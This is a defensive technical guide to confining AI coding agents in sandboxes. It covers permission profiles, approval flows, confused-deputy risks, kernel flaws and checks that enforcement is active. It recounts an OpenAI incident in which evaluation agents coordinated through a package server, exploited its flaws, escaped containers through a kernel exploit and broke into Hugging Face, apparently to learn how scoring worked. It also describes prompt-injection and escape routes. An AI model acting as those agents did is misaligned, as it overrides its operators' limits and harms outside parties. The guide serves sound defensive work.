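| 2 | Use `/dev/null` and `/dev/urandom`, and read a private `/proc` | Ordinary programs expect them | Very little, since a private `/proc` hides colleagues' processes |
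| 3 | Read `src` and `lib` | The compiler's input | The shop's code could leak if the agent found a way to send it |
| 4 | Write `src` | The agent writes the function here | Damage to the source, which a copy elsewhere can repair |
| 5 | Write `lib` | Saving the library | A stranger's code enters the project |
| 6 | Read and write `tmp` | The compiler's intermediate files | The agent could fill the disk |
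| 7 | Read and write `out` | Saving the compiled program | A colleague might run that program outside the sandbox |
| 8 | Read and run `out` | Timing the function | Code that nobody has reviewed runs on the machine |
| 9 | Use `/dev/nvidia0`, `/dev/nvidiactl` and `/dev/nvidia-uvm`, with device commands | Access to the first card | A driver flaw could expose the whole workstation |
| 10 | Write under the private `/proc` | CUDA sets thread names there | The agent's processes may be able to alter one another |
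| 11 | Create non-executable files in memory | Some NVIDIA drivers seem to need them | Data can exist without leaving a file to examine |
| 12 | Fetch one fixed address with `curl`, and read the list of trusted certificates | Downloading the library | The server's operator sees the request and chooses what to send back |

The profile leaves out the home directory, the shared `/tmp`, the second card and the GPU's performance counters, because a timing test needs none of them. The launcher points `TMPDIR` at the project's `tmp` and turns off CUDA's cache, which the program doesn't need if `nvcc` compiles for this exact type of card.

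This profile is a first draft, and its author has to test it with the workstation's own driver. Grant 11 is the obvious one to try removing, because the evidence conflicts on whether CUDA needs it. The tests should include source code that doesn't compile and a GPU function that crashes, since two of the seven developers in Alhindi and Hallett's study forgot to account for what their program needed when something went wrong.

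The task divides naturally into three stages, and only the first two grants are necessary in all of them:

| Stage | Keeps | Loses | Main things it can no longer do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch | 1, 2, 5, 12 | 8 of 12 | Read the source, compile into `out` or use the GPU |
| Build | 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7 | 6 of 12 | Use the network or the GPU, or directly run what it has built |
| Run | 1, 2, 8, 9, 10, 11 | 6 of 12 | Use the network, read the source or change any file on disk |

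In the build stage, the agent edits the source, checks the library's hash, unpacks the library into `tmp`, and compiles. In the run stage, the program prints its timings, and the launcher passes them back to the agent. The launcher starts a new process for each stage, so the agent can repeat the cycle as many times as needed. Sandlock's overhead is 5 milliseconds per launch, so a hundred rounds of building and running would add about one second.

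Any hostile code in the library can run in the third stage, but there it has no network connection and cannot alter any files. Under a single profile for all stages, it could also have changed the source, left files for later and used `curl`, though only to contact the one permitted address.

The split does little about the most serious exposure. The compiled program still needs grant 9, and a driver flaw could let it take over the kernel that enforces all the other limits. Fewer programs have that access, and only for the seconds a timing run takes, but a single program could still exploit the flaw. Colleagues on the workstation share this risk, which they did not choose. If nobody trusts the library, the run stage should be in a virtual machine with its own card or on a machine that holds nothing else. The profile also sets no limit on GPU memory or time, so the launcher should stop runs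 that take too long and reserve the card while it measures, which also keeps colleagues' jobs from distorting the timings.

### Who approves an addition

Halfway through, the agent may decide that it needs a second library. Someone or something then has to decide whether to widen the profile.

OpenShell can let the agent draft the change. NVIDIA's *Use Policy Advisor* describes how a blocked web request returns an error that identifies the missing rule. The agent reads the current policy, proposes an addition and waits for a developer to approve or reject it. Because the agent knows exactly which file it wants, it can propose a narrower rule than a hurried developer might write. But an agent following an injected instruction can propose an equally narrow rule for the attacker's server and give a plausible reason for it.

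A program can take over part of the review. zredlined (2026), an OpenShell contributor, proposed a prover that examines the policy as it would stand with the requested addition. If the prover finds no new risks of the kinds it checks for, OpenShell approves the addition in about a second. Otherwise, a person decides. This spares people many trivial requests. However, the prover can't determine whether the task needs the addition, so unneeded permissions that look harmless can build up without human review.

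According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, Codex can instead have a separate agent review requests to cross the sandbox boundary. The reviewing agent gives a decision and a reason. If it refuses a request, the main agent must find a safer way or ask the user. Like the reviewing model in Claude Code's auto mode, the reviewing agent can misjudge a request.

Whoever answers an approval request should be able to decide only that request. *When Answering Is Administering* (2026) shows that in some coding agents, an approval reply can also change the standing rules used to check the agent's later actions.

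### How exceptions wear a profile down

Approvals that are each sensible can still add up to a poor profile. Claude Code's users approve more than nine in ten of its permission prompts. If an agent asked for five additions in each session and the operator approved nine in ten, the profile would gain 90 entries over twenty sessions. Retries make this worse, because an agent that retries a blocked request ten times can produce ten prompts, and a tired operator may take the repetition as a sign that the agent needs access. ShoreGuard's *Approval Flow* describes a web interface for OpenShell that lets the operator narrow a proposed rule before accepting it, but also lets them accept all pending rules with one action.

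Each addition to a profile also combines with what the profile already allows. If an agent can read r locations that hold sensitive data and send to d outside destinations, data could leave by r × d routes. With three sensitive directories and four destinations there are twelve routes, and a fifth destination adds three more. The operator who approves the fifth destination sees one new host name and probably isn't thinking about the three directories whose data could be sent there.

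Setting a fixed maximum on a task's permissions limits the damage that additions to its profile can do. *ClawLess* (2026) uses a solver to check that a sandbox never holds a right that the agent above it lacks. The same check could compare every addition with the task's maximum. NVIDIA's OpenShell instead lets an administrator set one global policy for all sandboxes, and then rejects changes to any single sandbox's policy. The global policy has to cover the needs of every sandbox, so each agent gets permissions that only the others use.

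Letting additions expire after each session is probably the better default for most teams. The next session then starts from the reviewed file. Besides refused requests, the launcher can log which entries the agent uses, so the author can try removing any that go unused for a month. If the agent asks for the same library in every session, the author can add it to the toolchain image so that the profile needs no network entry for it.

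## How allowed services, files and credentials extend an agent's reach

Each entry in a profile names something the agent can reach directly. If the entry is a service, that service has its own access rights and may use them for the agent. An internal server, for example, may have an internet connection, an administrator's password or other teams' data. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can* (2026) warns that if an agent takes over an allowed destination, it can reach whatever that destination can. Often the agent doesn't need to take over the service, because the service uses its rights for anyone who sends it a request.

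### A compiler that overwrote the billing file

The standard example, from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, is much older than AI agents. Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, let users run its compiler and name a file for the debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics in a file in its home directory, so Tymshare gave it the right to write there. That directory also contained the company's billing file. One user named the billing file as the place for debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had the right to write in that directory, and the compiler destroyed the billing records.

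The user had no right to change that file. The compiler had that right only so that it could save statistics, and it could not tell the system whose authority it was using for which file. Hardy calls a program a confused deputy when someone tricks it into using its authority for them.

Hardy considered having the compiler check file names, but some users had good reasons to send output to other directories, and the list of sensitive files would keep changing. Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose between its two sources of authority, and then found programs that needed more than two. Hardy's preferred solution is a capability, a reference that identifies a file and carries the right to use it. The user would give the compiler an open file, as the shell does for `cat`, and couldn't pass on a right they didn't have. Rajani, Garg and Rezk later proved in *On access control,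 capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that capabilities and ordinary access control are fundamentally different.

An AI agent can itself be the deputy. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives a condition for this, which in plain words is:

```text
the agent is a confused deputy if
    the user may not access the resource,
    the agent may access it, and
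    the agent accesses it in a task the user started
```

An employee who asks an agent for everyone's salaries may get them if the agent has its own access to the personnel database.

The path can run through more than one agent. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, where one message contains an instruction to make a payment. The agent passes the instruction to a second agent that handles finance, but doesn't pass on the task's read-only limit. The payment service receives a valid credential and makes the payment. It can verify who is calling, but can't detect that the instruction came from a stranger's email.

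With a sandbox profile, the roles are usually reversed. The agent makes the request, and the deputy is something on the allowlist.

### When the reachable set equals the granted set

The reachable set R equals the granted set G if nothing outside the sandbox uses rights that the profile doesn't grant to act on what the agent sends or writes. A read-only `/usr` and a private temporary directory that the launcher deletes after the session both meet this condition. The `out` directory in the CUDA profile doesn't, because a colleague may run the compiled program with their own rights.

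For a profile with several services, the author can work outwards from G:

```text
R = G
repeat until R stops growing:
    for each service or program s that the agent can influence through R:
        add to R whatever s could do as a result
```

Deciding what `s` could do is the difficult part. Miller and Shapiro show that one can bound a program's authority from permissions alone, or get a tighter bound by also considering how other programs behave. Suppose a package server gives its clients packages and can itself contact any website. A profile author who considers only the server's permissions adds every website to R, while one who also relies on its intended behaviour adds only some packages. The smaller estimate is more useful for everyday work, but it holds only while the server behaves as intended.

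### OpenAI's package server

OpenAI relied on the smaller estimate in its research environment until July 2026. Its technical report describes containers in which models worked on training and evaluation tasks with tools such as a shell and Python. Some tasks allowed limited browsing through a shared web cache, while others had no internet access. Many tasks required software packages, so the containers could contact an internal installation of Artifactory, JFrog's package server. This sensibly avoided direct contact with public registries, but the server had internet access to download packages, and many workloads used the same credential for it.

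The needed set N therefore contained only the ability to download packages, while G also included a shared account that could store files. OpenAI assumed that the server would be used only for packages and that agents on different tasks would stay separate.

The second assumption failed without any software flaw. On May 12, an agent whose training task lacked a necessary file left a note on the server asking whether another agent could upload it. Other agents found the note and added their own, and the server became a message board. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, notes that Artifactory doesn't isolate its users' activity. Agents could see which packages others were fetching even before they exchanged messages.

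The agents had to exploit a flaw in the package server to reach the internet. By May 26, they had found a way to make the server send web requests of their choice, a weakness called server-side request forgery. In late June, they used a different flaw, in how the server renewed credentials, to gain administrator access to it.

OpenAI's staff saw signs of this several times:

| Date | What they saw | What happened next |
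|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July outage were still unaware of the message board |
| June 27 | A security tool detected scanning inside the research network, and responders traced it to an evaluation that was using the package server for messages and as a route through the network | On-call staff advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop |
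| July 5 | After the package server failed, responders found that someone had gained administrator control of it | OpenAI took it offline, rebuilt it and resumed cybersecurity evaluations on July 7 |
| July 19 | A security tool reported unusual use of the package server's credentials | OpenAI stopped the evaluation and connected it to the Hugging Face intrusion the next day |

In its July 5 response, OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads, blocked the known flaws and restricted the requests agents could make. But the server still had internet access and let agents store information. On July 8, agents reached the internet through it again by a new route. They also rebuilt the message board, using directory names to hold their messages. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), creating those directories didn't require a login, so removing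 the shared credential didn't prevent it.

The agents were working on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can exploit a given software vulnerability. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI ran it without the safeguards used in its products. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by an OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. If a task is impossible, no sandbox profile can grant the access needed to solve it, and a persistent agent may keep looking for other ways to get a passing score.

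On July 9, an agent gained control of the virtual machine around its container and tried to contact the internet directly. OpenAI's network controls blocked the attempt, but the agent then got out through the package server, which the same controls allowed it to contact.

METR counted about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board between July 8 and 13. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions to the tests, while METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked. The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, which process datasets, and downloaded four private code repositories. Each system they entered gave them more credentials. One stolen object contained 136 production keys, according to InfoQ's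 *Swarm of OpenAI Agents Exploit Artifactory Zero-Day to Escape Sandbox*.

### OpenAI's changes to networks and isolation

On July 20, OpenAI began requiring every workload in this environment to run in a microVM and at first denied all outgoing connections. It cut off the environment's access to the package server and later removed the server from the environment. People disagree about the incident's broader lesson. In *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, Horatau (2026) considers the incident an ordinary failure to separate systems that shared a component.

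OpenAI's longer-term rules prohibit high-risk workloads from having "direct or transitive" internet access. The word "transitive" is the important change because it limits R as well as G. A container that can't contact the internet now breaks the rule if it can contact a server that will do so on its behalf.

Two independent layers enforce the network limits, one at the sandbox and one in the surrounding cluster. OpenAI is also adding controls to stop a compromised service from changing its own network boundary. It is isolating, restricting or replacing the services that agents can still contact, and developing tools that use its own models to test these limits regularly.

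A cached internet service is still an exception, and high-risk workloads may use it for specific purposes. Other workloads may get permission to fetch live pages through it. In May, agents in a separate training experiment used the web cache to write to Hugging Face with other people's exposed credentials and to set up a relay there. A cache that serves only stored copies is much safer than one that passes on new requests, because an agent can't use stored copies to change the original site.

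### Package mirrors without shared state

GitLab suggests four repairs for a package server:

- Block functions that an ordinary client never uses, such as administration and credential renewal.
- Let the server contact only the registries it copies from.
- Raise an alert for unusual activity, such as connections that stay open or many requests for packages that don't exist.
- Protect any internal service that untrusted code can contact as carefully as one on the open internet.

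Limiting the server's own connections is probably the most valuable of these, because it still helps when the server has an undiscovered flaw. In Miller and Shapiro's model, new access can come only from existing access, so an agent that takes over a server with no route to the internet doesn't gain one. A server that can contact public registries still gives the agent a smaller route to the internet, since anyone can publish on many of them.

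A stricter option is a read-only mirror, which agents can only download from. A trusted job downloads approved packages, checks their hashes and copies them to the mirror. The mirror never fetches anything at an agent's request, so it needs no internet connection while agents use it.

A read-only mirror must prevent agents from leaving any information behind, including in directory names. A cache that fills on demand isn't read-only in this sense, because one agent's download creates an entry that another can see. A trusted job should therefore fill the mirror beforehand, or each session should get its own copy.

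The main drawback of a package mirror is that an agent has to wait when it needs a package the mirror doesn't have. The mirror may also have software flaws, and an agent that took it over could change what other agents receive. In July, an evaluation workload made OpenAI's package server store an image the agent chose under the name of a trusted container image. The next machine to request the trusted image could have run the replacement, though OpenAI found no evidence that any did. Requesting images by hash instead of by name protects against this, because the client can detect when the contents are wrong.

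### Sockets that lead to privileged services

A service with more rights than the agent may also run on the same machine, behind a Unix socket, possibly as root. Anthropic warns that allowing Docker's socket in a profile effectively grants access to the whole host, because the service behind it can start containers with far more rights than the agent has.

Some of these services are easy to overlook. On WSL2, which runs Linux inside Windows, a Linux program starts a Windows program by sending a request over a Unix socket. Claude Code's sandbox blocks that socket. Otherwise, a sandboxed command could start a Windows program outside the sandbox.

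Anthropic's sandbox runtime denies all Unix sockets by default, according to Grida's *Sandbox Runtime (srt)*. This is a good default, but it breaks some normal work. Many developers keep their private signing key in a signing agent, a separate program that signs data on request so that other programs never see the key. Apache Magpie's *sandbox troubleshooting* reports that signed Git commits failed in the Linux sandbox even when the profile made the signing agent's directories readable and writable. The only setting that lifted the block allowed every Unix socket on the machine.

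Seccomp can detect when a program creates a Unix socket but not which socket it will connect to, so it can't allow only the signing agent's socket. A macOS sandbox profile can name a single socket. On Linux, Landlock version 9 and later can do the same, so a sandbox that adopts this feature could allow connections to the signing agent's socket and no other.

Even a rule that allows access to only one socket doesn't limit what the AI agent can request through it. If the socket connects to a signing agent, the AI agent can have a commit signed that the developer has never seen, and other people will take the signature as proof of the developer's approval. It is safer for the AI agent to leave its commits unsigned and for the developer to sign them after review.

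If the agent does need a privileged service, a small program called a broker can sit between them and accept only a few narrow requests. For the web shop, a broker could start one fixed test database through Docker and refuse everything else. Someone has to write and maintain the broker, and if it lets the agent supply an image name or directory, it will become another confused deputy.

### Files that trusted programs run later

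An agent can also affect what happens after it has finished by changing a file that another program will run. For example, the developer's next terminal window will run the shell start-up files with all the developer's rights. The sandbox runtime always blocks writes to these files, Git hooks, and settings for editors and MCP servers. This rarely gets in the agent's way, because few tasks need to change them. However, the block is a denylist, so it won't protect a project file that some tool runs automatically unless that file is on the list.

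Build scripts and tests are harder to protect because changing them is often the agent's job. When a developer runs the web shop's tests after the session, the agent's code runs outside the sandbox. It can also run there without a command from the developer. According to Anthropic, Claude Code starts language servers, which analyse code as people edit it, outside the sandbox. Some language servers run parts of a project's build to analyse it.

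An agent that can propose code changes can also gain the access rights of a company's build server. During the Hugging Face intrusion, agents changed a private repository and opened a draft request to merge the change. Hugging Face's build system automatically ran the new code, which contacted an outside server even though the change was never merged. Reviewing changes before merging them is therefore too late if the build server runs proposed changes with access to the network or secrets.

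Files that contain only data can have the same effect. The agents uploaded specially made datasets to Hugging Face, and flaws in the software that processed them exposed the server's credentials. A reviewer who checks only scripts and programs would miss such a file.

A good fix is to have the agent work on a copy of the project. After the session, the launcher lists every changed file and transfers only the changes that a person has reviewed and approved. Sandlock's option to hold back an agent's writes works well for this. Tests and builds that run before the review should run in a sandbox without credentials or network access.

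Reviewers miss things, especially in a change of several thousand lines. In Anthropic's study, testers approved most of the dangerous commands even though they had only one command to read at a time. The file that runs may also differ from the file that someone approved. *Approval Laundering* (2026) examines a related fault in coding agents, where the software around the model doesn't recheck an approval before acting on it and so exercises more authority than the user granted. Recording a hash of each reviewed file and refusing to transfer any file that has changed since prevents a late substitution, but it doesn't help if the reviewer misunderstood the code.

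### Credentials within reach

An agent with a stolen credential can use someone else's rights without finding any flaw. The easiest credentials to find are those on the developer's own machine, which Claude Code's sandbox leaves readable by default. Arrange Act Assert, a programming blog, recommends a setting, available since Claude Code 2.1.187, that hides listed credential files from shell commands and removes listed secrets from their environment variables. This helps only with secrets that someone has listed. Claude Code's own file-reading tool runs outside the sandbox, so the user also has to block those files in Claude Code's permission rules.

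OpenAI's shared credential let agents on unrelated tasks write to the same place. Sharing one account among many workloads also makes it harder to tell which agent did what. Each session should have its own short-lived credential with narrow rights, and the service must require that credential for every important operation, which the rebuilt package server did not do.

Agents can also leave credentials for one another. On July 19, agents running a different OpenAI model found key material that earlier agents had left in a readable part of the package server's cache, and used it to regain administrator access. After a break-in, an operator has to replace every key the attacker could have accessed and clear any storage that later sessions can read.

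Other keys come from outside the sandbox. On July 10, an agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset, each with write access, and shared them on the message board. File rules can't hide a key that is already on the internet, and only the account's owner or the service can revoke it. Network rules still help, because an agent can't use a key if it can't contact the service it belongs to.

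When a task needs keys, it is usually best for the proxy to add them to approved requests, so that the agent has no key to leave for another agent. The agent can still use the key's rights, however, and a proxy that adds a powerful key to every request for an allowed site is the confused deputy. Anthropic advises operators who give an agent broad credentials for such a site to make sure the agent can't use it to send requests elsewhere or to get data out.

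### Checking individual requests

Narrow request types reduce what a deputy can do with its rights. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) distinguishes giving an agent a tool from authorising a particular use of it. An audit of LangChain and LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which developers use to connect models to tools, found that all of them limit which tools an agent has, but none checks by default whether the values in a request are permitted. If the web shop's agent has a tool for changing the account that receives the shop's income, an instruction hidden in a customer's email could supply a stranger's account number in the correct format.

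Mellafe Zuvic's remedy, ScopeGate, checks each request against a policy before the tool runs:

```text
if the policy doesn't list the tool:                        refuse
if a restricted value isn't on its list:                    refuse
if a payment isn't a valid amount within the limit:         refuse
if the tool needs a key against repeats and has none:       refuse
otherwise:                                                  allow
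```

In a test with a simulated shop, LangChain's default code changed the payout account to the attacker's, while ScopeGate refused the same request. ScopeGate also refused all 48 prepared attempts to get around it. A model acting as the attacker, which saw the reason for each refusal, made 29 unauthorised requests in 40 tries, and none succeeded. In another test, all ten legitimate requests went through. These were small tests by the tool's developer, but they exposed a mistake in an early version, which accepted a payment whose amount was not a number.

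Such checks matter more with some models than with others. When injected instructions looked like part of the task, 12 cheaper models attempted the forbidden action 60% of the time on average, compared with 19% for 15 leading models.

The policy must come from a source the model can't influence. If a model compiles the list of approved accounts from the company's email, an attacker can add an account by sending a message. The allowed values also have to be few and known in advance, as in a shop with one payout account. Checking a request against a list doesn't show whether a refund to a real customer is justified, or whether a commit or build script is safe, because the danger is in the content of the request. For those requests, the operator has to rely on a credential with few rights and on someone reading the result before it takes effect.

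## Flaws in the enforcing layer: kernel bugs, missing enforcement and covert channels

A profile can grant exactly the right files, hosts and devices and still fail, because it depends on other software to enforce it. On Linux, the kernel does most of the enforcement, and the agent's commands also call the kernel thousands of times during a single build.

### One kernel for the rules and the agent

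Landlock, seccomp and containers are all features of the host's kernel, which stores each process's Landlock rules, system-call filter and user account in kernel memory. Every system call from the sandbox runs kernel code on values the agent may have chosen. If a flaw in that code lets a process write to kernel memory, the process can change those records, and the path lists, the filter and the container's limits then all fail.

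A flaw that only gives the agent's process root privileges leaves Landlock's rules in place, because they apply to root too. But root can usually change the kernel in other ways, such as by loading a driver, so the sandbox has to block those as well.

Agents have already used a kernel flaw to escape a container on a working system. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Agents Exploited Linux Kernel Flaw on Company's Own Systems* (2026) describes an episode on July 19, separate from the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's agents found that the kernel of the machine they were running on had a recently published flaw. They found a public exploit, adapted it, escaped a package-server container and gained root on the machine. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that agents inside OpenAI's systems could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security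 monitoring tool. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, later gave organisations three days to install the fix. Since the flaw was already public in July, an up-to-date kernel would probably have stopped the agents.

### What a system-call filter removes

A filter can stop an agent from calling faulty kernel code, although it can't repair the flaw. For example, the bug bounty company Bugcrowd reports that a flaw known as Copy Fail let any ordinary user become root on several major Linux distributions. Programs reached the faulty code through AF_ALG, a type of socket for using the kernel's encryption functions. Seccomp can block AF_ALG because the socket type is a plain number in the system call, and few coding tasks need this type of socket. Bugcrowd told operators who already blocked AF_ALG to patch at their normal pace, and those who exposed it to untrusted programs to patch within a day.

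Filters help much less with flaws in code that every program needs, such as opening files or reserving memory. Their value also depends on how many flaws an attacker knows. If there are F unpatched flaws and the filter leaves each one reachable with probability q, independently of the others, then:

```text
chance that at least one is reachable = 1 − (1 − q)^F
```

If a filter blocks nine flaws in ten, an attacker with five flaws has a 41% chance that at least one will work, and an attacker with fifty has a 99.5% chance. Real filters should do better, because many flaws are in rarely used code that a filter can block completely. Still, a filter that was good enough when usable flaws were scarce may become inadequate as their number grows.

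### The falling price of a kernel flaw

Kernel escapes used to seem a remote risk for most sandboxes. Finding a flaw and writing a reliable exploit took a specialist a long time, so attackers saved their exploits for valuable targets. AI has made both steps much cheaper. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, from November 2026, describes one run in which the company's cybersecurity model found 948 flaws in Linux that let a local user gain higher privileges. The run cost $1.2 million in model use, or about $1,270 per flaw.

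*OpenAI Just Found Nearly 1,000 Ways To Gain Root Access In Linux* (Leong, 2026) describes how AI agents divided the work of finding kernel flaws. Some agents chose parts of the kernel to examine, and others looked there for suspicious logic. A third group tried to reproduce each suspected flaw in a virtual machine and succeeded with 1,724. The last group turned 55% of those into working exploits, testing them against the kernel's built-in defences. It also drafted patches for people to review.

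Other laboratories have similar results. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos Preview, a model it announced in April 2026, produced without human help exploits that gain higher privileges on Linux. The model also combined four flaws into an attack that escaped both a web browser's sandbox and the operating system's. An AI system found Copy Fail in about an hour from a single prompt.

TechSpot's *AI is finding thousands of bugs in Linux* (2026) reports that Linux kernel maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman shared a graph showing a steep rise in catalogued security flaws. Most of these flaws are not sandbox escapes, because kernel developers catalogue almost any bug that might affect security.

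The same tools help defenders find and fix flaws, so the kernel may become harder to break over time. But operators have less time to install each fix, because the published change shows attackers where the flaw was. An agent may also find an exploit without a million-dollar search of its own if its profile allows a public code-sharing site, which is where OpenAI's agents found theirs.

The profile determines how many of the 948 flaws an agent could use from inside a sandbox, because some will need system calls, devices or namespaces that a tight profile blocks. But the rarity of kernel exploits is not enough reason to assume that a sandbox is safe.

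### Tests of escape from containers

*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents escape from containers. The researchers, from the UK government's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, built 18 tasks, each with a known weakness added on purpose. Four were in the management of a container cluster, eight in the container's settings or the software that runs it, and six in the kernel or its configuration. The agent had a shell and was told to escape, but not what the weakness was. It succeeded if it read a particular file outside the container. The whole test ran in a virtual machine, so an agent that escaped the container was still confined.

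| Weakness | GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, up to 2.5 million tokens per run | Claude Mythos Preview, up to 100 million tokens per run |
|---|---|---|
| Easy, such as a privileged container, a writable host directory or an exposed Docker socket | High success | At least one success on every task |
| Medium, including some known runtime and kernel flaws | 40% each | At least one success on every task |
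| Hard, needing longer or more specialised attacks | 0% | At least one success on every task |

Across all the tasks, GPT-5 succeeded in 50% of its runs. The paper gives Opus 4.5's rate as 49% in one place and 56% in another. GPT-5.2 succeeded in 27%, but it stopped early in 92% of its failed runs, so its score may understate its ability. Many runs cost about a dollar.

Mythos Preview's improvement is partly due to its larger budget, since success rates generally rose with the number of tokens. Only 14 of its runs failed, each after the agent crashed its own sandbox. Marchand et al. count a crash as a failure because it attracts attention and ends the agent's work. On the workstation that runs the CUDA task, a kernel crash would also end any jobs that colleagues were running there.

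These rates measure how well agents find and use a weakness that is present. They don't show how often a carefully configured and updated container fails, because none of the 18 tasks used one. During development, the agents also found four routes that the testers hadn't planned, two of which relied on default login credentials that the testers had left in the surrounding virtual machine. The testers closed each route they found.

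The easy tasks matter most in practice because their settings are common in developer tools and quick experiments. Operators can fix these settings without new software by removing privileged mode, host directories and management sockets from the container. Marchand and colleagues recommend treating plain Docker isolation as insufficient by default. They cite advice from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre to use a virtual machine at minimum, with a container inside it to remove unneeded rights.

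### What gVisor and microVMs change

gVisor keeps most of the agent's system calls away from the host's kernel. When a program in the sandbox asks for a new namespace, for instance, gVisor's own code creates an imitation of one. An attacker who finds a flaw in that code gains control of the gVisor process, which has a strict system-call filter, and then needs a second flaw that the filter leaves reachable. gVisor gives the example of CVE-2022-0185, a flaw in the Linux kernel. Programs in the sandbox never reach the faulty code, and the filter would block the necessary calls even from a compromised gVisor process.

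An agent that compromises the guest kernel in a microVM still needs a second flaw to reach the host. Bugcrowd lists gVisor and the microVM Firecracker as unaffected by Copy Fail.

The start-up times below are approximate figures from Wang and Zheng.

| Construction | Start-up | Compatibility | GPU access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandlock | 6 ms | Runs ordinary programs on the host's kernel | The host's driver |
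| Bubblewrap | 30 ms | The same, with a private file tree | The host's driver |
| Docker without root | 300 ms | Needs a container image | The host's driver |
| gVisor | 200 ms | Some build tools run slowly or rely on details it doesn't imitate | The host's driver, for supported versions and commands |
| Firecracker | 100 ms | Runs a real Linux kernel, but the host must support hardware virtualisation | Traditionally none, so GPU work needs another kind of virtual machine |

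If every command gets a new microVM, a delay of a tenth of a second each time adds ten seconds over a hundred commands. An agent that keeps one microVM for the whole session incurs that delay only once, which is negligible compared with its model's response time. Compatibility and GPU access are usually better reasons for choosing something other than a microVM.

Inside a microVM, Landlock depends on the virtual machine's own kernel and fails if that kernel is compromised. Limits enforced by the host still hold, such as which directories it attaches to the virtual machine and which connections it permits. The developer's private keys should therefore be kept out of the virtual machine, not just hidden by a rule inside it. At OpenAI, limits of this kind blocked a direct internet connection even after an agent had taken over the virtual machine in which its container ran.

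### Enforcement that never started

An agent doesn't need to exploit a flaw if the sandbox's rules aren't being enforced. NemoClaw, NVIDIA's package for running agents such as OpenClaw inside OpenShell, sets Landlock to `best_effort`. According to NVIDIA's *Review Sandbox Hardening*, a kernel without Landlock then silently skips the Landlock rules, leaving only ordinary file ownership and permissions. An operator can't tell from the profile or from a successful task whether Landlock is active.

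Limits can also miss some processes. NemoClaw's start-up program caps the agent at 512 processes and 65,536 open files. But a shell opened with `openshell sandbox connect` starts outside the agent's group of processes, so it gets the container software's default limits. If this matters, NVIDIA recommends setting both limits in the container software, where they apply however a process starts.

Sandlock takes the stricter approach of refusing to run on kernels that lack the features it needs. In Claude Code, the user must first turn the sandbox on. If it then can't start, perhaps because bubblewrap is missing, Claude Code by default runs commands without it. Anthropic provides settings for organisations that want to prevent this:

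```json
{
  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
    "failIfUnavailable": true,
    "allowUnsandboxedCommands": false
  }
}
```

With `failIfUnavailable`, Claude Code exits at start-up if the sandbox can't run, so it won't start on native Windows, where the sandbox doesn't exist. If the sandbox fails later, Claude Code blocks the commands that should have run inside it. This is the right behavior for unattended work, because the agent would otherwise run with the user's full rights.

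The setting doesn't guarantee that every layer is active. On Linux, the sandbox can start without the optional filter that blocks Unix sockets, and a command might then reach a privileged service that the operator believed was blocked. Another option, for running Claude Code inside a container, weakens the sandbox considerably and is safe only if the container provides the necessary isolation.

### Commands that run again outside

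The third setting above, `allowUnsandboxedCommands`, controls what happens when the sandbox blocks a command. By default, Claude can examine the failure and ask to run the same command without the sandbox. In an interactive session, the decision depends on the permission mode:

| Permission mode | What happens to the retry |
|---|---|
| Manual, or automatic acceptance of edits | The user sees a prompt marked "unsandboxed" |
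| Auto mode | A separate model reviews the command |
| Bypass permissions | The command runs without a prompt |
| Don't ask | Claude Code refuses it |

An existing permission rule can approve an unsandboxed retry without a prompt. For example, a rule that allows every `curl` command also lets `curl` rerun outside the sandbox, where it can contact any host. The user probably meant to allow `curl` only within the network allowlist, but the rule doesn't include that limit. A user who wants to keep unsandboxed retries available can add a rule that requires a prompt before each one.

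The fallback exists because some good tools don't work in the sandbox, and without it a developer might turn the sandbox off for the whole session. The fallback works well for someone who reads each prompt but poorly for an unattended agent, because blocking an action is most useful when the agent is doing something its operator didn't expect.

Even with the retry off, commands on the user's list of exceptions still run outside the sandbox, and a broad exception can cover a script that the agent can edit. Until version 2.1.285, a project's settings could also turn the retry back on after the user had turned it off in their personal settings. A developer who opened a stranger's project could therefore lose the restriction without changing any settings.

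### Checking that a profile is in force

The best tests try something harmless that only the sandbox would refuse:

- Query Landlock's version on the machine that will run the agent. Sandlock has a `check` command that reports which features the kernel supports.
- Have the agent create an empty file in a directory that its account owns but the profile doesn't make writable. The attempt should fail. A refused write to `/usr` proves little, because ordinary permissions normally refuse it too.
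- Have the agent contact an unlisted host, first through the proxy and then with a program that ignores proxy settings. Neither should get a reply.
- Read `/proc/self/status` from a sandboxed command. On an ordinary Linux kernel, `Seccomp: 2` means that a filter is active, though it doesn't show what the filter blocks.
- Repeat these tests for every way a command can start, including attached shells and tool servers.
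- On a spare machine, remove a component the sandbox needs and confirm that the launcher refuses to start.

In Claude Code, the agent itself has to run the test commands because, according to Anthropic, commands a user types at the shell prompt usually run outside the sandbox. Anthropic also says the tester should decline any offer to retry a blocked command. NemoClaw includes a script that tests Landlock's read-only rules while the sandbox runs. Kernel and sandbox updates can change the results, so operators should rerun these tests after each update.

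### Lampson's confinement problem

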